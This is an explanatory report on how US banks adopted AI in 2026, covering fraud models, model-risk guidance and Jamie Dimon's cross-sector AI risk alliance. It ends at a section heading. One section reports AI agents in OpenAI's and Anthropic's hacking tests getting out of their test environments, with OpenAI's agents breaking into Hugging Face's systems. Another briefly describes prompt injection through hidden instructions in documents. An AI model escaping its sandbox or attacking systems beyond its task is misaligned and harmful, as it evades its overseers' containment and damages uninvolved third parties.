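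Moynihan also said that the bank had approved more than 300 use cases, "all of which have good economics". Of these, 114 used generative AI, the kind that writes text or computer code, and 34 were fully implemented. It is unclear whether all 34 used generative AI. His words, as quoted in Constellation Research's *Bank of America's AI usage*, suggest that they were among the 114 generative cases, which he described as live. In that case, the bank had fully implemented about 30 percent of its generative projects. CIO Dive (2026) counted the 34 among all the approved cases, which would put the share at about 11 percent of all projects. A live tool that isn't fully implemented is presumably used by only some of the staff who will eventually have it.

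Citigroup chief executive Jane Fraser said that nearly nine in ten employees were using the bank's AI tools, and she credited the tools with speeding up product development, InvestmentNews reported. The figure came without a stated frequency of use, so it could include people who tried a tool once as well as those who use one all day.

### Fraud detection: a model that decides in a moment

Fraud detection is one of the oldest uses of AI in banking. In its letters to shareholders, JPMorgan Chase says it has worked on machine learning for more than ten years and names credit and fraud among the areas where it has seen benefits. Banks have little alternative, given the volume of payments. According to PYMNTS, JPMorgan's customers spent $535.8 billion on debit and credit cards in the second quarter, or nearly $6 billion a day.

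Banks keep the details of their fraud models secret, but the usual design is well known. When a customer taps a card, the system receives the amount, shop, time and place, along with a record of how the customer normally uses the card. A model trained on a great many past payments to recognize which combinations tend to be fraudulent then gives the new payment a score. Using score ranges set in advance, the bank lets low-scoring payments through and blocks those with very high scores. For scores in between, it may text the customer to ask whether the payment is genuine, or send the case to an investigator.

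Nobody checks most of these decisions before they take effect, because the customer is waiting at the till. Investigators review the alerts afterwards, and customers report charges they don't recognize.

Even a good model raises many false alarms, because fraud is rare. Suppose 1,000 of a million payments are fraudulent, and the model catches 900 of them but wrongly flags half a percent of the genuine payments. That makes nearly 5,000 false alarms, so about 85 percent of the alerts concern honest customers. The bank can require a higher fraud score before it acts, which annoys fewer people but lets more fraud through.

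The model can also become less accurate even if nobody changes it, because criminals change their methods and the patterns it learned no longer match what they do. The bank may not hear about the fraud it missed until weeks later, when customers read their statements. It may never find out whether some of the payments it blocked were genuine, which leaves an incomplete record for training the next version.

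### Meeting preparation: a model that writes a draft

Bank of America's newer tools help client-facing staff "prepare more thoroughly for the client meetings", as Moynihan put it. Tools of this kind usually combine a search system with a language model. For example, a banker might ask for a briefing on a company she is about to visit. The system searches the records she has permission to see, such as the company's accounts and loans, notes from earlier meetings and the bank's research. It passes the most relevant passages to the model, which writes a one- or two-page summary. The banker reads it, corrects it and takes it to the meeting.

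The search may miss a document, and the summary will look just as complete without it. The model may also misstate a number, for example by writing that a loan requires the company to keep its debts below four times its earnings when the limit is three. A banker who knows the client will probably notice, but a colleague who took over the account last week may not. A badly set up search could bring in confidential papers from another client's deal.

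The banker is the safeguard here, but comparing every figure with the original documents uses up much of the time the tool saved her. If she stops checking because the last twenty briefings were fine, nobody is reviewing the output, even though the bank officially has a human reviewer. Mary Erdoes, who runs JPMorgan's asset and wealth management business, cautioned investors in February that such output still needs professional judgment, PYMNTS reported.

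Some employees have very little time to check an AI assistant's answers. Bank of America (2026) announced in July that more than 18,000 of its employees use EricaAssist, an assistant for staff who serve customers. A new generative version offers guidance in under three seconds, and the bank says the assistant shortens the average call by nearly a minute. An employee with a customer on the line can catch an answer that sounds wrong, but can hardly stop to read the policy behind it.

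Banks still tend to see this as the safer way to start. In a survey reported by ABA Banking Journal (2026), they favored uses that support a person's judgment, such as document review, research and compliance testing, over tools that deal with customers or make decisions alone. That is sensible as long as the person reads the output. Fraud models act alone far more often, but banks have long experience with them and eventually learn about many of their mistakes, whereas a small error in a briefing may never be noticed.

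### How a bank approves and monitors a model

Model risk management is the set of checks a bank makes on a model before and while relying on it for decisions. American banks had built these checks around guidance that regulators issued in 2011. On April 17, 2026, the Federal Reserve, the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC) and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, replaced that guidance. They also withdrew older documents on credit scoring and on models used to detect money laundering, according to Orrick's *Agencies Overhaul Model Risk Management Guidance for Banks* (2026).

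The agencies define a model as a "complex quantitative method, system, or approach" that uses statistical, economic or financial theory to turn data into numerical estimates. A system that estimates the chance of fraud is therefore a model. The definition excludes simple spreadsheet sums and software that only follows fixed rules, such as one that blocks every payment over $10,000. Patomak's *Banking Regulators Replace Comprehensive Model Risk Management Guidance with Risk-Based Approach* notes that the definition covers AI unless it is generative or agentic.

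The OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026) lists the main stages, which are easiest to follow with a fraud model:

- **Development and testing.** The builders set out what the model is for and try it on past payments that it did not learn from.
- **Validation.** Reviewers, usually people who didn't build the model, examine its "conceptual soundness", meaning whether the method suits the purpose. They also compare its scores with what later turned out to be fraud, which the agencies call outcomes analysis.
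- **Governance.** Bank policy determines who may approve the model, for which payments and within what limits.
- **Monitoring.** Staff track how much fraud the model catches and how many honest customers it stops. If the results slip too far, they retrain it or take it out of use.

A bank that buys its model from a supplier has the same reasons to validate it, and the agencies also discuss purchased products. Validation can be difficult, since the supplier may not want to reveal how its product works.

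The guidance is not binding. The agencies write that "non-compliance with this guidance will not result in supervisory criticism", and they expect it to matter mostly to banks with more than $30 billion in assets. Smaller banks may still find it relevant if they use many models or unusually complex ones. The FDIC's version of the old guidance set the threshold at $1 billion, according to the law firm Sullivan & Cromwell. Big banks probably won't dismantle their controls, because they spent years building them and a bad fraud model loses money even if examiners don't object to it.

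More important for the tools that banks were promoting in July, the agencies excluded generative AI and AI agents because they are "novel and rapidly evolving." The guidance covers conventional fraud models but not language models that write meeting briefings, and it applies to none of Bank of America's 114 generative AI use cases.

Sullivan & Cromwell stress that banks using these tools remain subject to the general expectations for risk management and governance that apply to everything a bank does. But those expectations are broad, and American Banker objected that regulators had left many concerns, especially about AI agents, for bankers to sort out. It cited a report by Gallagher Re and MIT that found American lawsuits related to generative AI had grown by 978 percent between 2021 and 2025, while standard insurance policies left large gaps. The percentage is less dramatic than it sounds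 because hardly anyone was using generative AI in 2021, but the insurance gaps are a real problem for a bank that relies on such a tool.

The agencies had a reasonable excuse for waiting. Outcomes analysis works for a fraud score because a payment is either fraudulent or not, but a client briefing has no single right answer to compare it with. The bank can ask experienced staff to grade a sample, or test the tool with questions whose answers it knows, but neither method covers everything employees will ask. Agents are even harder to evaluate because they take many steps, and an early mistake can spoil the later ones. A bank can limit which systems an agent may reach, log what it does and require a person to approve payments.

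Updates are another difficulty. JPMorgan can decide when to retrain a fraud model it built itself, but an outside developer may replace its frontier model every few months. If a bank has built a tool on that model, the tests it ran in May might not hold for the version it uses in September.

In April the agencies planned to ask banks and others "in the near future" for information about banks' use of AI, including generative AI and agents. Until they issue something more specific, each bank has to write its own detailed rules for the tools spreading fastest among its staff. Dimon's wish for a shared view of safeguards makes some practical sense, since hundreds of companies are working out similar rules separately.

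### What banks expected to gain

The financial services firm D.A. Davidson asked banks what they expected from AI over the next two to three years. The 73 respondents predicted that expenses would fall by an average of 4.5 to 5 percent and that revenue would rise by 2.5 to 3 percent, S&P Global (2026) reported on July 9. Banks with more than $50 billion in assets expected larger changes, with expenses falling 5.6 percent and revenue rising 3.1 percent. The sample is small for a country with several thousand banks, and the forecasts come from institutions that are mostly already spending money on AI.

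S&P Global's report describes the expense benefit as about twice the size of the revenue benefit. That is roughly true of the percentages, but they are percentages of different amounts. A bank's revenue is normally much larger than its expenses, or it would make no profit. For a bank with revenue of 100 and expenses of 60, the forecasts come out like this:

| Forecast | Cut in expenses | Worth | Gain in revenue | Worth |
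|---|---|---|---|---|
| All banks, low end | 4.5% of 60 | 2.7 | 2.5% of 100 | 2.5 |
| All banks, high end | 5% of 60 | 3.0 | 3% of 100 | 3.0 |
| Banks over $50 billion | 5.6% of 60 | 3.4 | 3.1% of 100 | 3.1 |

The two gains are worth about the same amount of money. The example is realistic because Bank of America's expenses were 58.72 percent of its revenue in the second quarter.

A dollar of extra revenue usually adds less to profit than a dollar of savings, because new business has costs. In the first half of 2026, JPMorgan's capital markets businesses did $6.5 billion better than the bank had expected, which added $1.5 billion in expenses, Barnum said on the July call. If AI revenue came with costs in the same proportion, a gain of 3 would leave about 2.3. Savings would still be worth somewhat more, but not nearly twice as much.

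Only 11 percent of the respondents, or about eight, said that cost savings were measurable, although about 35 percent said they had put "quantifiable use cases" into practice. They may have been able to count hours or documents but not convert them into dollars.

If each of EricaAssist's 18,000 users took 40 calls a day, saving a minute per call would free up 12,000 hours a day. But the bank's costs would fall only if it then employed fewer people or avoided hiring some it would otherwise have needed. To calculate the saving, the bank would have to know how many people it would have employed without the tool.

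Many banks plan to spend the savings rather than keep them. Managers told D.A. Davidson's analysts that they expected to hire more staff who bring in revenue, which the analysts called "changes to income statement geography". A bank that replaces 50 back-office clerks with 50 lenders may become more profitable, but its expenses won't fall.

### From counting users to counting money

By October some banks were giving investors dollar figures for the benefits of AI. Moynihan said that 130 to 140 AI projects had cost Bank of America $400 million and were generating $800 million in benefits, and that the bank planned to double its AI budget the following year, according to PYMNTS's *Banks Stop Counting AI Hours and Start Counting Returns* (2026). In France, Société Générale expected AI to provide up to $669 million of the $2.1 billion it planned to save by 2029. Investors can hold a bank to such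 figures much more easily than to a count of prompts.

Two dollars back for each dollar spent is a good return, if the bank has measured it well. Bank of America's expenses were about $18.6 billion in the second quarter alone, so the $800 million, if it is a yearly figure, equals only about 1 percent of what the bank spends in a year. Large banks in the D.A. Davidson survey were hoping to lower expenses by 5.6 percent, while Bank of America's "benefits" may include extra revenue or the estimated value of employees' time as well as actual savings.

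In July the bank's finance chief, Alastair Borthwick, had already credited AI with helping to bring its efficiency ratio down to 59 percent, Fortune (2026) reported. The ratio, which measures expenses as a share of revenue, had been above 62 percent a year earlier. But the bank's expenses had risen 8.4 percent over that year. The ratio improved because revenue had risen faster, by 14.6 percent, helped by growing loans and deposits and busy markets, according to Statementdog's *美國銀行 (BAC) 2026 Q2 法說會逐字稿*.

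Borthwick thought headcount was the best basic measure of efficiency, and it had fallen 1 percent in a year. The bank grew this much without adding staff, which is some evidence for his view. But it is weak evidence about AI, because rising markets can increase a bank's trading and investment income without new employees or software.

The clearest effects were in smaller units. Dimon said JPMorgan had cut jobs by 30 or 40 percent in some "discrete areas" and had offered most of the affected employees work elsewhere in the bank. An analyst asked him whether a bank could follow Block, a payments company that had cut 40 percent of its workforce and cited AI as a reason. Dimon expected "huge efficiency in certain parts of the company" but gave no target for the bank as a whole. JPMorgan had just raised its forecast of the year's expenses by $2.5 billion, mainly because business was strong, and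 its technology budget for 2026 was about $19.8 billion. He thought expense growth might slow in 2027 or 2028 but would not promise it.

### Who keeps the benefit

Dimon doubted that shareholders would keep much of the gain from AI. "The ultimate beneficiary of AI will be our customers," he told analysts. He argued that if banks could keep what technology saves them, JPMorgan's profit margin would already be 80 percent after two decades of computerization. Competitors buy the same technology and cut their prices or improve their service, and other banks have to follow.

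In the example above, the bank starts with a profit of 40, and the two gains at the high end of the survey would raise it to about 46. If Dimon is right, most of the extra 6 will eventually go to customers as lower fees, better interest rates or quicker service, though a bank that moves early may keep more of it for a while. Dimon had some interest in making this argument, because analysts were pressing him to promise wider margins and he wanted to keep spending. The argument also depends on strong competition, which some services have more than others. Companies that issue bonds can easily compare banks' fees, but many people leave their savings in the same account for years.

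Such competition would leave banks little choice but to adopt AI, even if it never makes them much richer, because a bank that didn't would have higher costs than its rivals. Dimon expected smaller banks to get similar tools through suppliers such as Fiserv and FIS, which provide software to many banks. These banks would not need a technology budget like JPMorgan's, but they would depend on a supplier's model that they had few means of testing. A fault in that model could affect many of them at once.

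## July and August 2026: Dimon asks other chief executives to join

A fault in a widely used AI model can cause problems well beyond banking, because utilities, airlines and telephone companies buy from many of the same suppliers as banks. Each company sees only the problems that affect it. In July 2026, while banks were describing their AI plans to investors, Dimon telephoned other chief executives to propose that they share information. The calls became public on August 5, when Reuters reported them, citing two unnamed people familiar with the effort.

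### What the two sources described

Private Banker International, retelling the Reuters story, reported that Dimon had personally contacted the heads of large banks, regional lenders and technology companies. He and ACI had also approached other possible members, and an ACI team was working on how to refocus the group and expand its work on AI.

Members were to exchange what they knew about AI's uses, risks and safeguards. The accounts give no examples, but a railroad and a bank, for instance, might both use an AI agent built on the same frontier model to handle suppliers' invoices. After the developer updates the model, the railroad notices that its agent has begun approving invoices that it used to pass to a person. The bank would want to know about this promptly. But the existing channels mostly serve one sector each and were built to share news of attacks, so the railroad has little reason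 to use them to warn the bank about a problem that didn't come from an attack.

The sources also expected ACI to serve as a forum for responding to problems as they arose, and to work with government officials to identify the main risks from AI and other technology.

Accounts of the government's role differ slightly. Private Banker International described "engagement with the Trump administration", while InvestmentNews described coordination with federal regulators. FStech's *JPMorgan chief ‘scouting CEOs for cross-sector AI group’* reported that Dimon and ACI's other leaders wanted to pass on the group's conclusions to guide policy. MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *JPMorgan CEO Leads 40-Company Effort to Tackle AI Risks* reported that Dimon told CNBC the group would "both give advice and take advice from the government".

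A week earlier, President Trump had said that his administration was considering new safeguards for AI, as long as they did not slow American innovation or help China get ahead, according to Benzinga's *JPMorgan CEO Jamie Dimon Is Quietly Rallying CEOs* (2026). This gave companies that wanted a say in those safeguards a reason to organize quickly. The White House did not immediately respond to Reuters' questions.

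In August, ACI and Dimon were trying to arrange calls with prospective members. FStech reported that they meant to finalize the group by the end of 2026. *Dimon leads industry push against AI risks* (IBC World News, 2026) reported that it was expected to be "fully operational" by then. They still had to settle who would join and what members could safely tell one another.

Dimon said in a statement that ACI's leaders had seen the need to prioritize AI "years ago". That is hard to reconcile with ACI's launch statement from only six months earlier, which did not mention AI, though he may have been thinking of private discussions in the older Tri-Sector group. Although Dimon was the one calling other chief executives, on CNBC he gave the credit to Tom Fanning, ACI's executive chairman, and said of himself, "I am like a support cast member." The effort's dependence on Dimon is a weakness, because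 few people can get the heads of so many large companies to take their calls, and FStech noted that he was reportedly planning for his successor.

### Companies contacted, not companies recruited

InvestmentNews wrote that the outreach had "already drawn" more than 40 companies, which reads as though they had joined. Several headlines gave the same impression. Mark (2026) titled his article *Dimon recruits 40-plus firms for AI security alliance against critical infrastructure threats*, but contradicted that title a few lines later by writing that the companies "got the call".

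ACI and Dimon had only contacted the 40 companies. Private Banker International described them as companies the outreach covered, and Governance Intelligence's *The week in GRC* (2026) and IBC World News both wrote that they had been "approached". Other details in the Reuters story also suggest that the companies had not yet joined. ACI had not disclosed any results, and its leaders were still trying to set up introductory calls to discuss possible cooperation. ACI announced an expanded membership on September 29, nearly eight weeks after the story.

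The figure of 40 covers approaches by both ACI and Dimon. Nobody has published how many telephone calls Dimon made himself.

All these articles retell a single Reuters exclusive, so their agreement isn't further evidence that the two sources were right. But Dimon and ACI both gave Reuters statements, and neither seems to have disputed the story.

InvestmentNews' headline also described the effort as a push to manage AI risks "across banking", but the article lists energy, utilities, telecommunications and transportation as well. Other accounts add water companies, airlines and railroads. The headline's mistake is understandable, since Dimon is a banker and so were many of the people he personally called. JPMorgan was the only bank among ACI's nine founders, although AIG and Mastercard are also financial companies.

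Banks already had their own ISAC, coordinating council and several regulators, so another group made up only of banks would have added little. But they lacked a regular way to find out whether power companies' AI tools were any safer than their own.

The outreach was also a change of plan for ACI. In May, its leaders wanted a small organization with a limited number of well-equipped operators. By August, they had contacted more than four times as many companies as had founded ACI.

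### The attacks on water systems

Reuters' sources said that recent cyberattacks on water systems in Minnesota and other states had made sharing information more urgent. The attacks were in the national news in the last days of July, so they probably did not prompt Dimon's first calls, but they gave him a recent example to use in later ones.

Cynthia Kaiser, a former deputy head of the FBI's cyber division, told Fortune (2026) that researchers would be right "to treat it like it’s Iran until proven otherwise". She cited Iran's geopolitical motives and its recent history of attacking water systems. In 2016, American prosecutors charged a group of Iranian hackers over an attack on a small dam near New York City. Motive and past behavior are reasonable grounds for suspecting Iran first, but they are not technical proof that it was responsible.

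The immediate effect on residents seems to have been limited, at least in Minnesota. The state's technology agency said that as of July 30, no community there was asking people to change how they used water.

Local water plants often lack the money and knowledge to install the latest patches, Fortune (2026) reported. Attackers target them because they are fairly easy to break into and because people panic when something happens to their water. Neither reason has much to do with AI. Attackers have little need for Mythos when a plant is years behind on its patches, because they can use methods that have been public for years.

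The attacks were therefore better evidence for ACI's original purpose of protecting sectors that depend on one another than for its new focus on AI. AI is still relevant, because faster exploits do the most harm to operators that patch slowly, such as small water plants. A large bank can hire people to speed up its own repairs, but it can do little to speed up those of the town utility that supplies water to cool its data center.

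### AI agents that got out of their tests

MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East tied Dimon's push to different events, opening its article with "In the aftermath of AI agents going rogue". On July 21, OpenAI confirmed that AI agents it was testing had broken into the working systems of Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models.

Before releasing a model, developers test how well it can attack computers. They normally do this in a closed environment with practice targets. The test is safe only if the model stays inside that environment, but OpenAI's agents got out and attacked a real company.

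OpenAI's disclosure led Anthropic to review its own cybersecurity tests. Anthropic found three incidents out of 141,006 (presumably individual test runs) in which its models had reached the internet from, or while interacting with, a test environment belonging to its partner Irregular.

On that assumption, a model got out about once in every 47,000 runs. A bank whose agents completed 10,000 tasks a day would reach 47,000 tasks in less than a week. The rate would not apply directly to a bank, because Anthropic was testing the models' hacking skills and a bank's agent might be reconciling accounts. But an agent inside a bank may already have access to customer records and payment systems, so it could do damage without getting out.

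It is unclear how much these incidents influenced Dimon. He began his calls in July, possibly before OpenAI's disclosure, and retellings of the Reuters story cite the water attacks as a motive but don't mention the agents. ACI's statement referred only to "a time of growing cyber threats". The link to the agents may be the magazine's own inference.

Banks plan for criminals who want money and for hostile states that want to cause disruption or steal secrets. This breach began in OpenAI's own test, so a bank that watches only for those enemies might miss the next case. It would do better to limit which systems an agent can reach, whatever its instructions, and to keep records that the agent cannot alter. Hugging Face had no part in the test and could not have made it safer, yet the agents broke into its systems.

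### The banks' separate effort to test models

InvestmentNews reported that banks also had their own effort, separate from Dimon's coalition, to "stress-test frontier AI models" for security weaknesses. Neither that article nor any other account of the Reuters story names the organizer or the banks involved.

The description best fits work that large banks had been doing since April. Insurance Journal's *Wall Street Banks Try Out Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) reported that JPMorgan, Goldman Sachs, Citigroup, Bank of America and Morgan Stanley were testing the model internally. Trump administration officials were encouraging banks to use it to detect vulnerabilities. BNY's chief executive, Robin Vince, told Axios' *Scoop* (2026) that the bank had early access to advanced cyber models from both OpenAI and Anthropic.

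If this is the effort InvestmentNews meant, it had no single organizer. The developers decided which banks got their models, officials encouraged the banks, and each bank did its own testing. A more formal joint program may also have existed without publicity.

It is also unclear what the banks were testing. To "stress-test" a model for vulnerabilities normally means to attack the model itself, for example by hiding instructions in a document to see whether the model obeys them. But the banks were mainly using Mythos to look for flaws in software, and Reuters reported in July that this was why they were interested in it. The two kinds of test protect against different problems. Even if a bank used Mythos to find every flaw in its payment software, its AI assistant could still reveal customers' balances to anyone who asked cleverly. Some testing of the models did take place, since Vince said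 the developers wanted feedback from real-world use.

Dimon's July proposal differed from the banks' work with Mythos, which required access to the restricted model and gave each bank a list of things to repair. His coalition was open to companies that might never be allowed to use Mythos, and its members were to share their experience of the AI tools they already had. A railroad, for example, could copy Citigroup's rules about what an AI agent may do without a person's approval, even though it has no use for a list of flaws in Citigroup's software.

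Much of what the banks learned from their testing stayed private. In a June letter, House Financial Services Committee Democrats (2026) asked the recipients what findings, risk assessments or recommendations from Mythos and Project Glasswing they had shared with members of the Financial Stability Oversight Council, which Congress created in 2010 to spot risks to the financial system. The lawmakers also asked what standards an institution had to meet to enter Glasswing, other than being a bank of global systemic importance. They evidently could not tell from public information how much the government knew, and an electric utility would have known even less.

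### Why a company might share its safeguards

Natnael Habtesion, chief security officer of Lumen, one of ACI's founders, praised the group's "recognition that threats to one sector rarely stay contained", Utility Dive reported. That risk might persuade a company to give away something it paid to develop.

Suppose a bank can process payments only if its own systems, power supply, telephone network and cloud provider are all working. Each year, the bank's own systems have a 4 percent chance of a failure that stops payments for a day, and each of the three suppliers has a 5 percent chance. If the failures are independent, the chance of at least one in a given year is 1 − 0.96 × 0.95 × 0.95 × 0.95, or about 17.7 percent.

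| What changes | Chance that payments stop for a day |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 17.7% |
| The bank removes all the risk in its own systems | 14.3% |
| Each supplier lowers its risk from 5% to 3% | 12.4% |

Even a bank with no failures of its own would face a 14.3 percent chance of losing a day's payments. A modest improvement at each supplier would help the bank more than eliminating its own failures, and would probably be easier to achieve. If the bank has a safeguard that would help its suppliers improve, the bank gains by giving it away.

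The figures are invented, and real failures are often not independent. If the bank and its suppliers all rely on the same AI model, one bad update could affect all four at once. That strengthens the argument for sharing, because the first company to notice the fault can warn the others in time to switch the tool off.

Safeguards are also easy to copy. A bank may spend months working out which payments an AI agent can approve alone and how to stop it when it misbehaves, but an airline could adapt those rules in a few weeks. The bank would lose no advantage by sharing them, because banks and airlines don't compete for the same customers. One benefit of recruiting across sectors is that companies in different industries have the least to fear from one another.

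### Why it might hold back

Lawyers are likely to object first. Antitrust risk has long made rivals careful. That risk is smaller between a bank and an airline, but Dimon was calling many banks, which compete with each other. The 2015 law on sharing cyber threat data was due to lapse again at the end of September, and it might not cover a bank's description of how its own AI agent had mishandled some invoices.

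Receiving advice can also be risky. If ACI's members agree that a person should approve every large payment an AI agent makes, and one member skips this step because it finds it too slow, a customer who later loses money can cite the agreement as evidence that the company knew of a safer practice. Some general counsels may prefer that their company never see the advice. A group can reduce this risk by keeping its recommendations vague, but that makes them less useful.

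Secrets are harder to keep in a large group. If 40 companies each let five people read a document, it has 200 readers, and an attacker needs to fool only one of them. A description of a safeguard may also reveal its gaps. Companies also have commercial secrets, and a bank can't explain how it supervises a new AI tool without explaining what the tool does. Dimon had invited both technology companies and their customers, so a member with a complaint about a model might have to raise it in front of the supplier.

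Free riding is another problem. Suppose 40 companies join, and each would have to spend $200,000 in staff time and legal review to write up a safeguard for the others. Each write-up is worth $20,000 to every other member. If all 40 take part, each receives 39 write-ups worth $780,000 in total. But a company that contributes nothing still receives the $780,000 and keeps its $200,000. Every member is therefore better off leaving the work to the others, and if they all do so, nobody receives anything.

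A group can require members to contribute before they see what others have written, although it is hard to force anyone to write something useful. It can also rely on its largest members. JPMorgan depends on so many other companies that it may gain more than $200,000 from its own write-up if enough of its suppliers follow the advice. In that case, it would contribute regardless of what other members did. This may be part of the reason the bank took the lead. Calls between chief executives can also help, because a security chief who wants to share a safeguard often can't overrule the company's lawyers, while the chief executive can.

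A small water utility does no harm by free riding. It has few safeguards to offer, and the bank, the telephone company and others in town are better off if it copies theirs. But it may not be able to afford to. The plants that Fortune described were short of money and skilled staff, and a bank's list of safeguards would not provide either, however well written.

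## September to November 2026: who joined and what the alliance says it will do

On September 29, 2026, eight weeks after Dimon's phone calls became public, ACI announced that it had grown from nine companies to nearly fifty. Dimon was its chair and Gordon Smith its acting chief executive. ACI also published seven aims, three of which concern AI models or the open-source code that those models can find flaws in.

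### The members

The Alliance for Critical Infrastructure listed its members by chief executive, under six "lifeline" sectors, and put an asterisk beside some of the names.

| Sector | Members with an asterisk | Other members |
|---|---|---|
| Financial services | Berkshire Hathaway, Citi, Goldman Sachs, JPMorgan Chase | AIG, American Express, Bank of America, BNY, Capital One, Mastercard, Morgan Stanley, Northern Trust, PNC, State Street, Visa, Wells Fargo |
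| Energy | ExxonMobil, Southern Company | American Electric Power, Chevron, Consolidated Edison, Duke Energy, Edison International, NextEra Energy, Xcel Energy |
| Information technology | Amazon, Cisco, Google | Apple, Dell, Microsoft, NVIDIA |
| Communications | AT&T, Verizon | Charter, Comcast, Lumen, T-Mobile |
| Transportation (leading names) | FedEx | American Airlines, Delta Air Lines |

The first four sectors account for 38 members, leaving about ten for transportation and water together. All nine founders remain, but Berkshire Hathaway is now listed under finance, represented by its chief executive, Greg Abel, instead of its energy business.

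The asterisks probably mark members of a board or executive committee. Dimon has one, as a chair would, and they are spread across the sectors. They can't mark the founders, because five of the nine founders don't have one, while Google and FedEx, which joined later, do. If so, finance has more seats on that board or committee than any other sector in the table.

OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta are not among the information technology members. Google is the only member whose models compete directly with the best from OpenAI and Anthropic. Microsoft and Amazon also develop models, but they matter to most other members as cloud providers, and NVIDIA matters as a chipmaker.

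ACI therefore has to learn about some of the most capable models without having their developers as members. It has good connections for this because JPMorgan, Amazon, Apple, Google and Microsoft were launch partners in Anthropic's Project Glasswing, though their agreements with Anthropic may limit what they can share. OpenAI and Anthropic, which have not joined ACI, did join another effort in August, when they signed a letter with Microsoft and more than a hundred other companies and organizations, according to International Business Times' *Big Tech Is Again Sounding the Alarm on AI* (2026).

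### Six more sectors in November

On November 24 the Alliance for Critical Infrastructure (2026) announced that chief executives from six further sectors had joined:

- chemical
- commercial facilities, such as hotels, stadiums and shopping centers
- critical manufacturing, which includes metals, machinery and vehicles
- the defense industrial base, meaning the companies that supply the military
- food and agriculture
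- healthcare and public health

ACI now covers 12 of the 16 sectors that the federal government recognizes. The other four are dams, emergency services, government facilities and nuclear power. Public bodies run much of the first three, and some of the electric companies in ACI own nuclear plants, so few large private industries are missing from ACI.

Wider coverage makes ACI's original work on dependencies more realistic, because a hospital needs oxygen from a chemical company and meals from a food supplier as well as power, water and a data connection. Adding members also makes the group harder to run, because more pairs of members have to trust each other with sensitive information. Nine members form 36 pairs, fifty form 1,225, and the November members add more.

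In healthcare, Errol Weiss of the Health-ISAC had warned in May about duplicated advice. ACI said in November that it keeps "a two-way channel" with ISACs, trade associations and coordinating councils. This is a little more definite than its earlier reassurances, but it does not settle whose advice comes first when ACI and these groups disagree.

### Who runs it and who pays

ACI is a non-profit, and in February it described its membership structure as "tiered". It did not explain the tiers when it launched, but companies in a higher tier presumably pay more or have more say. Cybersecurity Dive reported that in May ACI was setting up working groups and reviewing membership applications.

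ACI's leadership has changed quickly. Tom Fanning chaired the executive committee in February. By May, Ben Flatgard was chairman and Michele Guido of Southern Company was executive director. Dimon, the head of JPMorgan, then succeeded Flatgard, who works on the bank's policy staff. Smith's title suggests that ACI had not yet chosen a permanent chief executive.

No figures for ACI's budget or members' dues are public. American non-profits generally have to file yearly returns showing their income, spending and top salaries, so some of this should eventually become public. If ACI keeps its accounts by calendar year, its 2026 return is not due until May 2027.

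The amount members pay matters because some of the seven aims cost much more than others. If fifty members each paid $100,000 a year, ACI would have $5 million. That would pay for a small office, some exercises and a few publications, but only a little of the work needed to repair the open-source code that American infrastructure uses. Members can also lend staff, and for technical work a good engineer from Cisco or Google may be worth more than the dues.

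### What chief executives can do that security chiefs cannot

When the Alliance for Critical Infrastructure launched in February, Fanning spoke for it alongside Mastercard's chief security officer and an AT&T vice president for security and technology policy. He was already talking at the time of bringing together "executive decisionmakers", but the September list consists of chief executives.

The main difference between a chief executive and a security chief is authority over money and other departments. If a bank's security chief finds an old payment server that no longer receives patches, replacing it might cost $30 million and delay a new savings app by six months. The security chief can recommend the replacement, but the head of consumer banking, who has promised the app to investors, may object. The chief executive can decide between them that afternoon. In a crisis, the head of a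 bank can also call the head of a telephone company and get an answer that commits the whole company.

Washington has been interested in this for years. In April 2014 the White House asked the National Infrastructure Advisory Council, a panel of outside advisers, to study how chief executives could contribute to infrastructure security, including when they would have reason to take part, what the difficulties were, and how to keep them involved (National Infrastructure Advisory Council, 2015). A working group under Michael Wallace, a retired vice chairman of Constellation Energy, produced the council's report, *Executive Collaboration for the Nation’s Strategic Critical Infrastructure* (2015).

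Keeping chief executives involved may be the hardest part. They have little time, and their successors may have other priorities. Chief executives also can't do the technical work, so most of it will return to the security chiefs. ACI seems to expect this, since it addressed its November guidance to senior cyber and technical officers as well as chief executives.

Involving chief executives also makes antitrust compliance harder. A meeting of security staff from Visa, Mastercard and American Express looks fairly innocent, but the heads of those companies also control prices and contracts. An antitrust lawyer would want a written agenda and someone in the room to stop the conversation if it strays into those subjects.

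### Handling the cyber risk from language models

ACI's first aim is to understand "cyber risk created by LLMs" (large language models) and to set up processes to fix vulnerabilities and protect companies and individuals. It plans to keep doing this, which is sensible because each new model may find flaws that the last one missed.

Someone would have to test each new model on the software members use, or get the results from someone who had. Members would then need to rank the flaws, since a company that receives 2,000 reports in a week can't fix them all at once. A moderate flaw in an internet-facing payment system may need attention before a severe one in a machine with no outside connection. Each company would have to make its own repairs, because ACI doesn't run its members' systems. ACI could supply common ranking rules, early warnings and some pressure from other chief executives.

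Patching faster also makes it more likely that a faulty patch will stop a service. "Every change carries some risk. So does inaction," ACI wrote in November, when it recommended careful testing and staged rollouts. In a staged rollout, a company with 10,000 machines might patch 100 on Monday, another 900 on Tuesday and the rest on Wednesday. A faulty patch would then probably be caught after taking down 100 machines instead of 10,000. But 9,000 machines remain open to attack until Wednesday, and a capable model may take only a night to build an exploit from the patch.

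The obvious measure of progress is how many days members take to install an urgent patch on internet-facing systems. ACI could publish the median without revealing any one company's weaknesses, but it did not include such a measure with its aim. It also did not explain what it would do for individuals, who mostly depend on companies to repair the systems that hold their data.

### Making open-source code safer

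ACI also wants to create "a way to strengthen open-source code" and to keep making it safer. In May, Dimon suggested that the big banks jointly patch the open-source programs they all use, and ACI's aim extends that idea to other industries.

The first task would be to list the open-source programs members use, including those inside products they bought. If forty members do this, they can see which programs they all depend on and start with those.

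They would then have to find the flaws and get them fixed. AI has made flaws easier to find, so the people who check reports and write patches are likely to be the bottleneck. If fifty companies scan the same program with the same model, its maintainers may receive fifty reports of the same flaw. Recognizing the 49 duplicates, at half an hour each, would waste about 25 hours of their time. A shared team could instead check the flaw once and send one report with a proposed patch and a test.

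This is probably the aim ACI is best suited to. Every member gains from the repair without losing an advantage, and companies outside ACI get the patched code for free. The work also needs more money than a discussion group does. Anthropic gave $4 million to open-source security groups when it announced Mythos Preview, but ACI did not state an amount for its own aim.

ACI would also have to decide who learns about a flaw before the patch is public. Early warning lets members prepare, but each extra person who knows may leak the flaw. If ACI warns only its members, a community bank that uses the same program will start repairs later than JPMorgan. ACI could reduce this unfairness by keeping the advance notice short and passing warnings through the ISACs, whose members include smaller companies.

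### Secure adoption of language models

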